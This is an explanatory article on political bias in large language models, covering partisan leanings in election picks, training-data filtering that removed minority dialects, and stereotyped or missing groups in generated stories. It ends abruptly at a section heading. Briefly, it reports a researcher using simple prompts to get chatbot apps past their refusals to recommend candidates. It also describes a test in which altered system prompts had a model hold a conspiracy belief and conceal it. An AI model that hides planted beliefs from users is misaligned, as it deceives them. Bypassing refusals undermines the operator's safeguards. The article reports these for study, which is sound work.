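# Political bias in large language models: training data and deliberate instruction by those who control them

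## How a language model comes to favour some political views

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Its developer then adapts it to answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on these models. When asked political questions, they can favour one party or policy, leave out whole groups of people, or decline to answer. This may be because the text the model learned from was unbalanced, or because a controller told the system what to say. A controller is whoever can decide how the chatbot behaves in use: its owner, its developer, or a government with binding rules.

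Two language models can favour opposite parties. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in each of nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (earlier xAI), named the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The local electorate made some difference, but GPT still named the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok named the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

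Convovo had used both models through the API, the interface for software developers. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question, and an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh then used simple prompts to get the apps to answer too, and their recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. The apps therefore seem to have had the same preferences but been restrained from stating them. The test could not show how the models acquired those preferences.

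### Where politics can enter

A language model learns from a collection of text called a training corpus. Developers gather terabytes of web pages, books and other documents, then remove duplicates, spam and text that scores poorly on automatic checks for quality or decency. These filters determine whose writing stays in, though the people who set them may have had no political aim. Website owners also affect the corpus, because they can block the programs that collect text. Correcting a mistake in the corpus is expensive because the model has to be trained again on the corrected version. Outsiders can check a corpus only if its developer has published it, and few have. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares training text with models' answers, using three model families with open data. Only one of these, OLMo 3,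 also had open data for the later stages of training.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of learning. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in the corpus, and the training procedure slightly adjusts its internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. If more passages argue for a higher minimum wage than against it, a sentence that begins "The minimum wage should" becomes more likely to end in "rise", even though no developer entered that opinion. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In samples from four pre-training corpora, Ceron and colleagues classed about 5% of documents as politically left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The base version of OLMo 3 already favoured and opposed the same policies as the finished versions. The researchers stress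 that this is a correlation, which does not show whether different text would have produced different answers. Repeating pre-training is the most expensive change a developer can make. Companies seldom release the base models behind their chatbots, so outsiders mostly see the effects of pre-training combined with those of everything done to the model later.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using far less material than pre-training. The model first learns to imitate example answers. It then receives pairs of answers, one of which a human rater or another model has marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. The developer's written guidelines and the raters' own tastes can both influence the result. For OLMo 3, the main pre-training corpus was 4.05 terabytes, the set of example answers was 3 gigabytes and the set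 of ranked pairs was 810 megabytes. Political documents were rarer in the two post-training sets than in the web text, but they were more lopsided, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one among the examples and by 4.46 to one among the ranked pairs.

A company can redo post-training for a small fraction of what pre-training costs. Gab, a right-wing social network, appears to have done so with its chatbot Arya, whose answers placed it in the most conservative category of a political quiz in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. The tuning was rough, though, as Arya's answers varied between repetitions on 42.5% of 80 questions, and it sometimes scrambled the letters of the answer options. Developers publish some of their guidelines for post-training but rarely the examples or the ratings.

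The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users usually do not see. Whoever can edit it can change a chatbot's politics in minutes without retraining, as xAI did with Grok. Commercial operators often keep the text secret, but outsiders can still detect that something has changed. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tests a method for doing this. The method puts the same open questions to a model under a neutral system prompt and an altered one, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles answers between the batches many times to estimate how much difference chance alone would produce. In one experiment, the altered prompts assigned the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention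 that belief. The test was correct on 98 to 100 of 100 pairs of prompts, depending on the model, even though the questions were about politics in general. Somebody still has to read the answers to find out in which direction they moved, and the test cannot detect a slant that was there from the first day, because it only detects change.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* describes how ChatGPT writes search queries, finds and reads pages, and builds its reply from them. The answer then depends on sources outside the training corpus. An operator can easily favour or exclude sites, and publishers can influence answers by blocking AI access. Miyazaki and Hall studied voting advice from chatbots in Japan, where major news outlets do this and the model has to rely on sources that remain open.

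The links under an answer make web search the easiest stage to inspect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots, and 48.2% of them cited at least one partisan site that imitates a local newspaper. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. But slanted sources do not always produce a slanted answer, so the links are only partial evidence of bias. When Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, it cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet a Pew Research Center quiz classified it as "outsider left".

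Finally, the operator can filter the finished answer. A second program reads the reply and may block it or replace it with a stock sentence. Such a filter is easy to change, and the law sometimes requires one. From outside, a blocked answer can look just like a refusal the model learned in post-training. Comparing the app with the API helps a little, but the two may also differ in system prompt or model version, so a gap such as the one in Convovo's test is not enough to identify which layer caused it.

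### Leaning, leaving out and refusing

People use the word "bias" for several faults that need not occur together. The most familiar is leaning to one side. Ceron and colleagues use the word "stance" for a consistent tendency to support or oppose a particular policy, because "bias" suggests something in need of correction. A single answer may be an accident of wording, so they put each political statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always agreed would score 1, one that always disagreed would score −1, and one that gave mixed answers would score near 0.

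Omission means that a group rarely or never appears in answers where one could expect it to. For example, a chatbot might list a country's important writers without ever including one from a large minority. A political quiz would not detect this, because the chatbot has taken no stance on any policy.

A model may also refuse to answer. In the Brookings test, Gemini would not answer the quiz questions however often the testers repeated the request, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than the version before it. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports the same reluctance in Spain, with Grok and ChatGPT the most likely to state a preference. Refusals are politically biased when a chatbot will mock one party's leader but not the other's, whereas refusing everybody equally may be a kind of neutrality.

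### Baselines

Whether an answer counts as biased can depend on what it is compared with. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty. If the baseline is equal treatment of the two American parties, that answer leans left, because it makes only the case that Democrats more often make. An answer purely in favour would be equally biased. If the baseline is American public opinion, the answer against still leans left, since a majority has supported the death penalty for decades according to Gallup, but an answer purely in favour would not count as biased. Compared with opinion in Sweden, which abolished the death penalty long ago, arguing against it is unremarkable. Expert consensus can't serve as a baseline here, because experts can study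 whether executions deter murder, but their findings can't settle whether the state should execute people.

Experts do largely agree on some other questions. The LessWrong essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* gives the example of tariffs. There is ample evidence that tariffs cause harm, and most Republicans used to cite it with pride. A chatbot that had always been sceptical of tariffs would have moved left relative to the parties, even though its answers had stayed the same.

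Such differences may partly explain why a Swedish study reached a milder conclusion than the American ones. Researchers gave six models writing tasks on 107 political issues before Sweden's 2026 election and compared about 148,000 texts with the positions of the parties in parliament. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender. The tasks also differed from the Post's, so the milder result cannot be attributed to the baseline alone.

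Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no system can fully achieve it and offer eight ways to approximate it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that nobody has justified treating the zero point of a political quiz, or the spread of public opinion, as a neutral baseline. They propose that each side of an issue rate its approval of each answer from 0 to 1. An answer is ruled out if another answer gets higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' ratings.

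Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues. Approval of GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 on the more liberal side and 0.60 on the more conservative one. Grok 4.1 scored 0.61 and 0.60, but it was not neutral by their definition, because on nearly every issue some other answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other. Answers with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.69 and 0.68. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval doesn't show an answer is true, but they reply that most controversial questions depend at least partly on values. They also expect people to rate misleading arguments lower, and leave that for others to test.

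### Measuring a lean

Researchers mostly use one of three methods to measure a model's political bias. The first is to give it a questionnaire such as the Political Compass and add up how far it agrees or disagrees with the 62 statements. This is quick but forces choices that few users ever demand. The second is to make paired requests from opposite sides, such as for essays for and against stricter gun laws, and compare how readily and how well the model writes each. The third is to collect free-text answers and rate them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses five scales, including whether an answer belittles the user's viewpoint and whether it amplifies the question's political charge. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 American users ask the same election questions from their own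 accounts, with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Two AI judges then rated each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican).

Small choices in how a test is set up can change its result substantially. In the Washington Post test, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a repeat of the experiment in which the share fell to 62% without the Post's 30-word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's writing instructions. It fell to 15.8% when the author then kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The last step changes the baseline, because it involves a judgement about which disputes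 deserve two sides. On a stricter scoring that also counted a mere preference, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still leaned left to some degree.

### Accident, intention and neglect

A measured lean is not enough to establish whether anyone intended it. The same essay lists several ways a lean could arise by accident. Training rewards reliance on expert sources. Developers want one model to suit users in many countries, and in most English-speaking countries even conservatives accept public health insurance. Training against racist abuse may also make a model wary of ordinary conservative positions, because the two often appear on the same web pages. These are one writer's plausible conjectures, and the essay tests none of them directly.

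Deliberate steering is easy to recognise when the controller announces it, as Gab does in advertising Arya's "Christian values and conservative principles". Otherwise observers have to infer it. The Decoder suspects an intervention in Grok because the model leaned left on many subjects in the Post's test but took a purely right-leaning position on trans rights, a subject on which Musk's public views are well known. This pattern suggests steering, but observers cannot tell from the answers alone whether an instruction or a political slant in the training text produced it.

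Some developers find a political lean in a model and release it anyway, which falls between accident and deliberate steering. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own political tests, so they know about any lean those tests find. Leaving it in place is then a choice, even if nobody chose the lean itself. That choice may be defensible, because any correction needs a baseline, and a model trained to sit in the middle of American politics will be off-centre elsewhere. Ceron and colleagues decline to recommend equal shares of left and right in training data and ask developers to document what the data contains. Whether a lean counts as accident or neglect depends on what the company knew when it released the model, and the evidence for that is usually in internal test results.

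## Groups that are missing from training data and from answers

Groups usually start to go missing on the web itself, because some populations publish far more there than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traced 175,000 pages from C4, a large English training corpus, to the countries that hosted them. The United States hosted 51.3%. For every 10,000 American pages, India hosted about 340, the Philippines 10, Pakistan 6 and Nigeria 3, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The host country is only a rough guide to who wrote a page, because a newspaper in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia. The true gaps are therefore smaller, perhaps much smaller.

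Filtering by language excludes more people. The builders of C4 kept only pages that an automatic detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. This excluded people who write only in Yoruba or Odia, and may well have excluded pages that switch between English and Hindi. Multilingual corpora avoid this loss, but Dodge and colleagues point out that language detectors work disproportionately well for English. Groups can also be underrepresented because other people rarely write about them. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* examines combinations of gender, race and social class, and finds that English text mentions powerful groups most often and subordinate ones relatively rarely.

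### The C4 blocklist

Google used the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), now old by the field's standards, to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, which were among the largest English models of their day. C4 is still worth studying because outsiders could check what its filters removed.

Its builders started with the 1.1 billion English documents in the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They dropped lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, then documents that had fewer than five sentences or contained "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. These steps mostly removed menus and other debris. They also discarded any document that contained even one word from a list of offensive words, which was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed. The list includes slurs but also ordinary words such as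 "sex", so the filter could remove an article on a same-sex marriage bill as well as a pornographic advertisement.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with every step except the blocklist, to see what it had removed. The blocklist had cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the amount of text by about 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). The discarded documents were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that stayed, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

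The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated how much more often documents containing each kind were removed than chance would predict. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association with removal, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. In a hand-checked sample of 50 documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most removals in this small sample therefore met the standard set by the filter's builders, but the filter also removed a good deal of harmless writing about gay people's lives.

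The blocklist also affected dialects unequally. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and census data, to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English.

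These figures imply that African American English made up only about 0.11% of documents before the blocklist was applied, so the filter worsened a shortage that mostly existed already. The percentages also don't show how many documents Black Americans wrote, because Black Americans write news reports and scientific papers in standard English, which a dialect model built from tweets would usually class as White-aligned. Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists and predicted that models trained on such a corpus would perform poorly on text from and about minorities. They did not compare models trained with and without the filter, so the size of that effect is unknown.

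Some newer corpora filter differently. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, whose builders identify adult material by web address instead of vocabulary, using a list of about 3.7 million addresses of the kind schools use to control internet access. A medical article that mentions sex is not flagged if its site is not on the list. But the list can include social networks where only some posts are adult, which affects everyone who writes there. Many recent corpora also rely on classifiers, which learn from examples of good text and then score every page. A classifier needs no list of forbidden words, but it may give low scores to dialects that were rare in its examples, and outsiders cannot trace such a loss to one rule as they could with C4.

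### From a small share to none

A group can be missing from a model's answers even when filtering has left it in the training data. Suppose a model has learned that 95% of weddings in a certain region are Hindu and 5% are Muslim, and a user asks for a story about a wedding there without mentioning religion. If the model always chose the most likely option, it would never write about a Muslim wedding, whereas if it chose in proportion to what it had learned, 5% of its stories would be about one.

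Operators can set a model anywhere between these two with a number called the temperature, which controls how random its choices are. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, and the share of Muslim weddings becomes

0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.0025 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 0.0028, or about 0.3%.

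In 1,000 stories the group would appear about 3 times instead of 50. A real model generates one word or part of a word at a time, so a couple's religion may depend on several choices and the numbers would differ. The effect also depends on how unequal the groups are in size. If the other 95% consisted of nineteen groups with 5% each, squaring would not change any group's share.

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, and compared the religions and castes in them with the 2011 census. When they simply asked for a birth story that mentioned caste where relevant, the "General" castes, those outside the government's categories of disadvantaged groups, appeared 34 to 54 percentage points more often than in the population. Hindus were over-represented in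 every state and for every ritual. Muslims, who make up 14% of Indians, were nearly absent.

Seth and colleagues call this a winner-take-all pattern. They argue that a lack of data cannot explain it, since Wikipedia and other common training sources contain plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims. Their argument is plausible but indirect, because they had no good information about GPT-4's training data and so could not measure how far the model exaggerated what it had learned. They used the API's default settings, and the usual default temperature of 1 does not sharpen the model's probabilities. If the model did amplify the majority, the amplification probably arose during training.

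### Whose opinions the models give

Post-training can narrow a model's answers in this way even when the temperature does not. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reported an early example, using a test called OpinionQA. The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each option instead of having it write an answer. They could then compare the model's spread of opinion on each question with the spread among all respondents or within any of 60 demographic groups.

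Their measure of agreement accounts for some answers being closer together than others. For each question, the researchers placed the options on a scale, such as 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"). They then calculated the smallest total movement of probability along the scale that would turn the model's distribution of answers into the human one, called the 1-Wasserstein distance. They divided this by the largest possible distance, which is the number of options minus one, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over all questions. If everyone in a group said "a great deal" and a model put all its probability on the next option, the distance would be 1 and the score 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If it put all its probability on "not at all", the score would be 0.

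All 60 groups agreed with the American public more than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as little as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The base models agreed most with moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. OpenAI's base model davinci, for example, had an agreement score of 0.801 with people who earned less than $30,000 and 0.777 with those who earned $100,000 or more. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708. The order reversed, but the bigger change was that agreement fell with both groups.

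All nine models poorly represented people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the raters in OpenAI's published account of its post-training were 65 or older. This is consistent with the adapted models' results but cannot be the whole explanation, because the base models also did badly with these groups and were not trained on the raters' judgments. Older and widowed people may write less of the text on the web.

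The adapted models also lost variety within the groups they did resemble. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%, and its approval of President Biden was also above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers matched the most common opinion among liberals and moderates much better than they matched the spread of opinion within those groups. Comparing only majority views would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers left out Democrats who disagreed with the majority.

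Asking the models for a missing group's view helped only a little. The researchers chose 500 especially contentious questions and told the models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to that group's views, but by a similar amount for most groups, so the gaps between groups remained. All nine models are now obsolete and the multiple-choice format is artificial, but the study is still useful because it compared base models with adapted ones.

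### Students, workers and couples

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, looked for missing groups in stories instead of opinions. Between August and November 2023 they had ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 write 500,000 stories of up to 100 words about life in the United States. They devised 50 situations (15 from the classroom, 15 from work and 20 from personal relationships) and wrote two prompts for each. One prompt described no difference in power, such as "an American student who excels in science class". The other added someone in a weaker position, such as a struggling student whom the star student mentors. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, and the prompts did not specify race, gender or sexual orientation.

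A program then extracted the characters' names and gendered words such as "she". The researchers checked it against 4,600 stories they had labelled by hand, and over 98% of what it extracted was correct. They estimated race from names using records of 27 million voters in Florida, who state their own race when they register. For example, 72.3% of the voters called Maria are Latino, so each Maria in a story added 0.723 to the Latino total and the remainder to other groups. The voter records have no separate categories for Pacific Islanders or for people of Middle Eastern and North African origin, so the researchers estimated these groups from the names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country.

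For stories without a weaker character, the researchers divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population, so a ratio of 1 means proportional representation. White characters made up between 71.0% and 84.1% of the characters, depending on the model and the setting, with a typical ratio between 1.25 and 1.34. The typical ratios for minorities ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in stories set at work. Women were slightly over-represented, with a ratio of 1.07, while characters with non-binary pronouns had a ratio of 0.10. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

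Counting names in fractions probably makes the models look more inclusive than they were. Almost no name in the stories had more than a 24% likelihood of belonging to a Pacific Islander, so the ratio of 0.66 came from adding up small fractions of names that mostly belong to other people. Readers would hardly ever have recognised a character as a Pacific Islander.

When a prompt added a character in a weaker position, many more minority characters appeared, mostly in that position. The table shows how often the five models combined used some of the names in the classroom stories, and what share of people with each name belong to the group.

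| Name | Likely group | Only student | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sarah | White (74.9%) | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White (88.0%) | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Latino (72.3%) | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Latino (86.9%) | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black (73.4%) | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African (71.2%) | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | Black (86.4%) | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |
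| Priya | Asian (68.2%) | 0 | 52 | 21 |

Five models each wrote 1,000 stories for each of 15 situations, producing 75,000 stories about a struggling student. The student was called Maria in 18% of them. Only PaLM 2 made Amari and Priya star students. In the stories about work, Priya was the weaker character 490 times and never the stronger one.

In a short 2025 version of the study, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. They describe minority characters as up to thousands of times more likely to be subordinate. Ratios this large are unstable, because a second star student named Juan would have halved the 1,380-to-1 ratio. The raw counts are better evidence, and they still show a large imbalance.

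In the stories, characters were often in the weaker position because they were foreign. In one by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in a Spanish class, although she has recently moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this. "An American star student who mentors a struggling student" describes only the star student as American, so a model might make the other student an immigrant for contrast.

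### Newer models

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, tested a related explanation, that the models favoured Americans because the user had mentioned an American. They first searched the same 500,000 stories for nationalities. Only 9,710 had a character from outside the United States, and characters of minority nationalities were over fifty times more likely to be subordinate than dominant. They then had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, more recent model, write 292,500 stories in which the stronger character, such as "a star student from Iran", came from one of 195 countries.

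They conclude that the bias towards the United States persists without the word "American" but is stronger with it. The new evidence is thin, because only 172 of the 292,500 new stories (about 0.06%) contained a foreign character, compared with about 2% of the older stories. The change of model may explain part of this drop, but the drop suggests that the word "American" explained a fair amount of the earlier pattern.

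Newer models can also omit a group while avoiding stereotypes. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a study in which six models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continued a story about a talking animal. The paper, *Neutrality Bites* (2026), reports that 57.2% of the 23,800 stories used "it" or avoided pronouns, 9,673 had a male animal, and only 513 (2.2%) had a female one.

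The models reached this result in different ways. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories, compared with 39.8% for people who had completed similar stories. OLMo 3 mostly repeated the animal's name or wrote "it", so it made the animal male in only 11.5% of its stories and female in 3.2%. Changing the temperature made little difference overall, as would be expected if training had already made the preferred options nearly certain, but the study did not test this.

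Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias and have inadvertently erased female characters. She calls this only a hypothesis, but it agrees with earlier work. For *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund had models write stories in Swedish and English. Dominant identities were often the default, and the models' safety measures could treat discussion of identity itself as inappropriate. If so, a rule against offensive talk about minorities can reduce all talk about them, much as the C4 blocklist did.

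Even when a group does appear, a model can flatten it by portraying its members as much more alike than they are. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) reviews research that counts this as a second form of erasure, alongside complete omission. People similarly tend to see members of dominant groups as more varied than members of subordinate ones. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, looked for the same tendency in ChatGPT by measuring how similar its texts about each group were to one another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in models' output, cites later work in which text about minority identities was more predictable than other text. One user in the interview study *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* asked ChatGPT for a Christmas picture of Black women and got "the same type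 of black women".

Post-training may be part of the cause. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some flattening to mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few kinds of answer. It adds that this especially harms groups long portrayed as one-dimensional. The text-davinci-003 results are an early example.

Flattening has practical consequences when researchers use models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a persona, such as "a 70-year-old Hispanic woman", and record its answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models this way and found that two gave opinions further from real people's than a random baseline. The models' self-descriptions were also more varied or more stereotyped for some groups than for others. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) attributes the problem to how personas are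 designed. Real people behave differently in different situations, but a persona keeps the same fixed identity in all of them, however much biographical detail is added. The paper also cites a review of 63 persona studies, only 35% of which reported anything about whether their personas were representative.

Models also still produce stereotypes, even when they do well on the standard tests for them. *Marked Personas* (2023) found more racial stereotypes in descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) reported that the latest models do so well on the best-known bias tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Those tests mostly ask a model to recognise a stereotype or complete a set sentence. The researchers instead collected 650,000 free-form stories from 23 models in 10 languages, and found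 over 1,500 traits that the models linked to particular groups too often. Not all of these were harmful, so they had people and models rate them for harm.

*Insidious by Design* (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok nothing but South African names. The stories about Black characters were sympathetic, but the study found that they were mostly about obstacles, while those about white characters were about where they were heading. The difference resembles the one between Maria and Sarah, but these stories had no hostile language that a filter might catch.

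### Names, baselines and invented diversity

Critics can fairly object that names are poor evidence of identity. Many Black Americans are called John or Sarah, and a 100-word story may contain nothing else that indicates a character's race. Florida's voters are not a perfect sample of the country, and Shieh and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia probably over-represents Anglicised names. The figures for omission are therefore uncertain, especially for groups whose names overlap with the majority's. Names are still relevant because a fictional character has no identity beyond what the text conveys, and readers draw conclusions from names.

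Choosing a baseline is a harder problem. Shieh and colleagues and Seth and colleagues used population figures, which are easy to find and give one clear number to aim for. But nobody has shown that fiction ought to match the census, and a story about one person cannot. There is no census of animals, so *Neutrality Bites* used stories written by people as its baseline. By that standard, GPT-5.1 wrote about too many male animals and OLMo 3 about too few, even though both wrote about almost no females. The human writers were also biased towards male animals, so matching them would reproduce the bias. Santurkar and colleagues similarly warn developers against using agreement with public opinion as a target, because a model that matched the public perfectly would repeat its prejudices.

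The comparison between strong and weak roles largely avoids both objections. Maria was the star student 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times. That gap does not depend on what share of real Marias, or of Americans, is Latino. If the models had assigned names without regard to role, the two counts would have been about equal. The evidence that models cast some groups as subordinate is therefore stronger than the evidence on exactly how much they omit them.

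The remaining objection is that pushing a model towards diversity can make it write falsehoods. Seth and colleagues saw this when they showed GPT-4 Turbo its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. Disadvantaged castes then appeared more often than their share of the population in some states, while General castes mostly remained over-represented in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. The model also invented caste names, at a rate of 18.2% in stories about Odisha and 2.4% to 4.9% in those about the other three states. Many of the new stories about Odisha described a ritual as "tribal" without naming any tribe.

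Marriages between the broad caste groups were far more common in the stories than in India, even before the researchers asked for variety. The rate was close to what would result from choosing the bride's and groom's castes separately at random. Each character could be plausible alone, but the couples together gave a false picture of Indian society. Google's image generator made a cruder error in 2024, when it added ethnic diversity to pictures of historical people.

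These cases are good reasons not to add a group's name to a story the model would have written anyway. They do not show that leaving the group out is more accurate, since a large set of Indian wedding stories with almost no Muslims also misrepresents India. Seth and colleagues note that users who directly ask for a story about a Muslim wedding do get one. But users then have to notice that Muslims are missing, which is difficult for anyone who sees only one or two stories.

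## The balance of left and right in training data

A training corpus can also contain more argument for one side of politics than for the other. To find out whether this affects a model's answers, some researchers have trained models on extra partisan text and measured how the answers changed. This tests cause directly, but it is expensive with large models. Others have counted the political documents in existing corpora and compared them with the finished models' answers. This method works for models of any size but can only find correlations.

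### Adding partisan text to small models

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pre-training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on text with a known slant. They assembled six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums. They filtered out hateful posts because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan text.

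The researchers then gave each retrained model the Political Compass test, which gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). GPT-2 wrote a reply to each of the 62 statements, and a separate program judged whether the reply agreed with the statement. RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences instead of writing replies, so the researchers had it complete "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

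Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News changed the economic score more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Using more partisan text and repeating it more often did not push RoBERTa to the extremes of the scale.

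All the retrained copies of a model had the same starting point and training settings, and only the text differed, so the text caused the differences between them. But the experiment cannot show how much of an ordinary model's lean comes from its corpus, because Feng and colleagues trained the models on concentrated partisan text at the end of pre-training. In an ordinary corpus, political documents are a small minority and are mixed in with everything else from the start.

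The researchers also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy changed little. In one hate speech test, it ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. In the misinformation test, it ranged from 86.0% (right-leaning Reddit) to 88.6% (left-leaning news), compared with 88.8% for the original model. Results differed more for particular targets. On hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, the left-leaning news version scored 90.2 and the right-leaning Reddit version 88.4. On hate speech against Christians, the right-leaning news version scored 89.6 and the left-leaning one 87.8.

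Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups. The evidence for the second claim is weak, since the right-leaning Reddit version did worst of all on hate speech against men. In the misinformation test, models were less likely to flag false claims from outlets that shared their leaning. Both right-leaning versions failed to flag a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, and both left-leaning versions failed to flag one by Bernie Sanders about water prices.

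### Counting political documents

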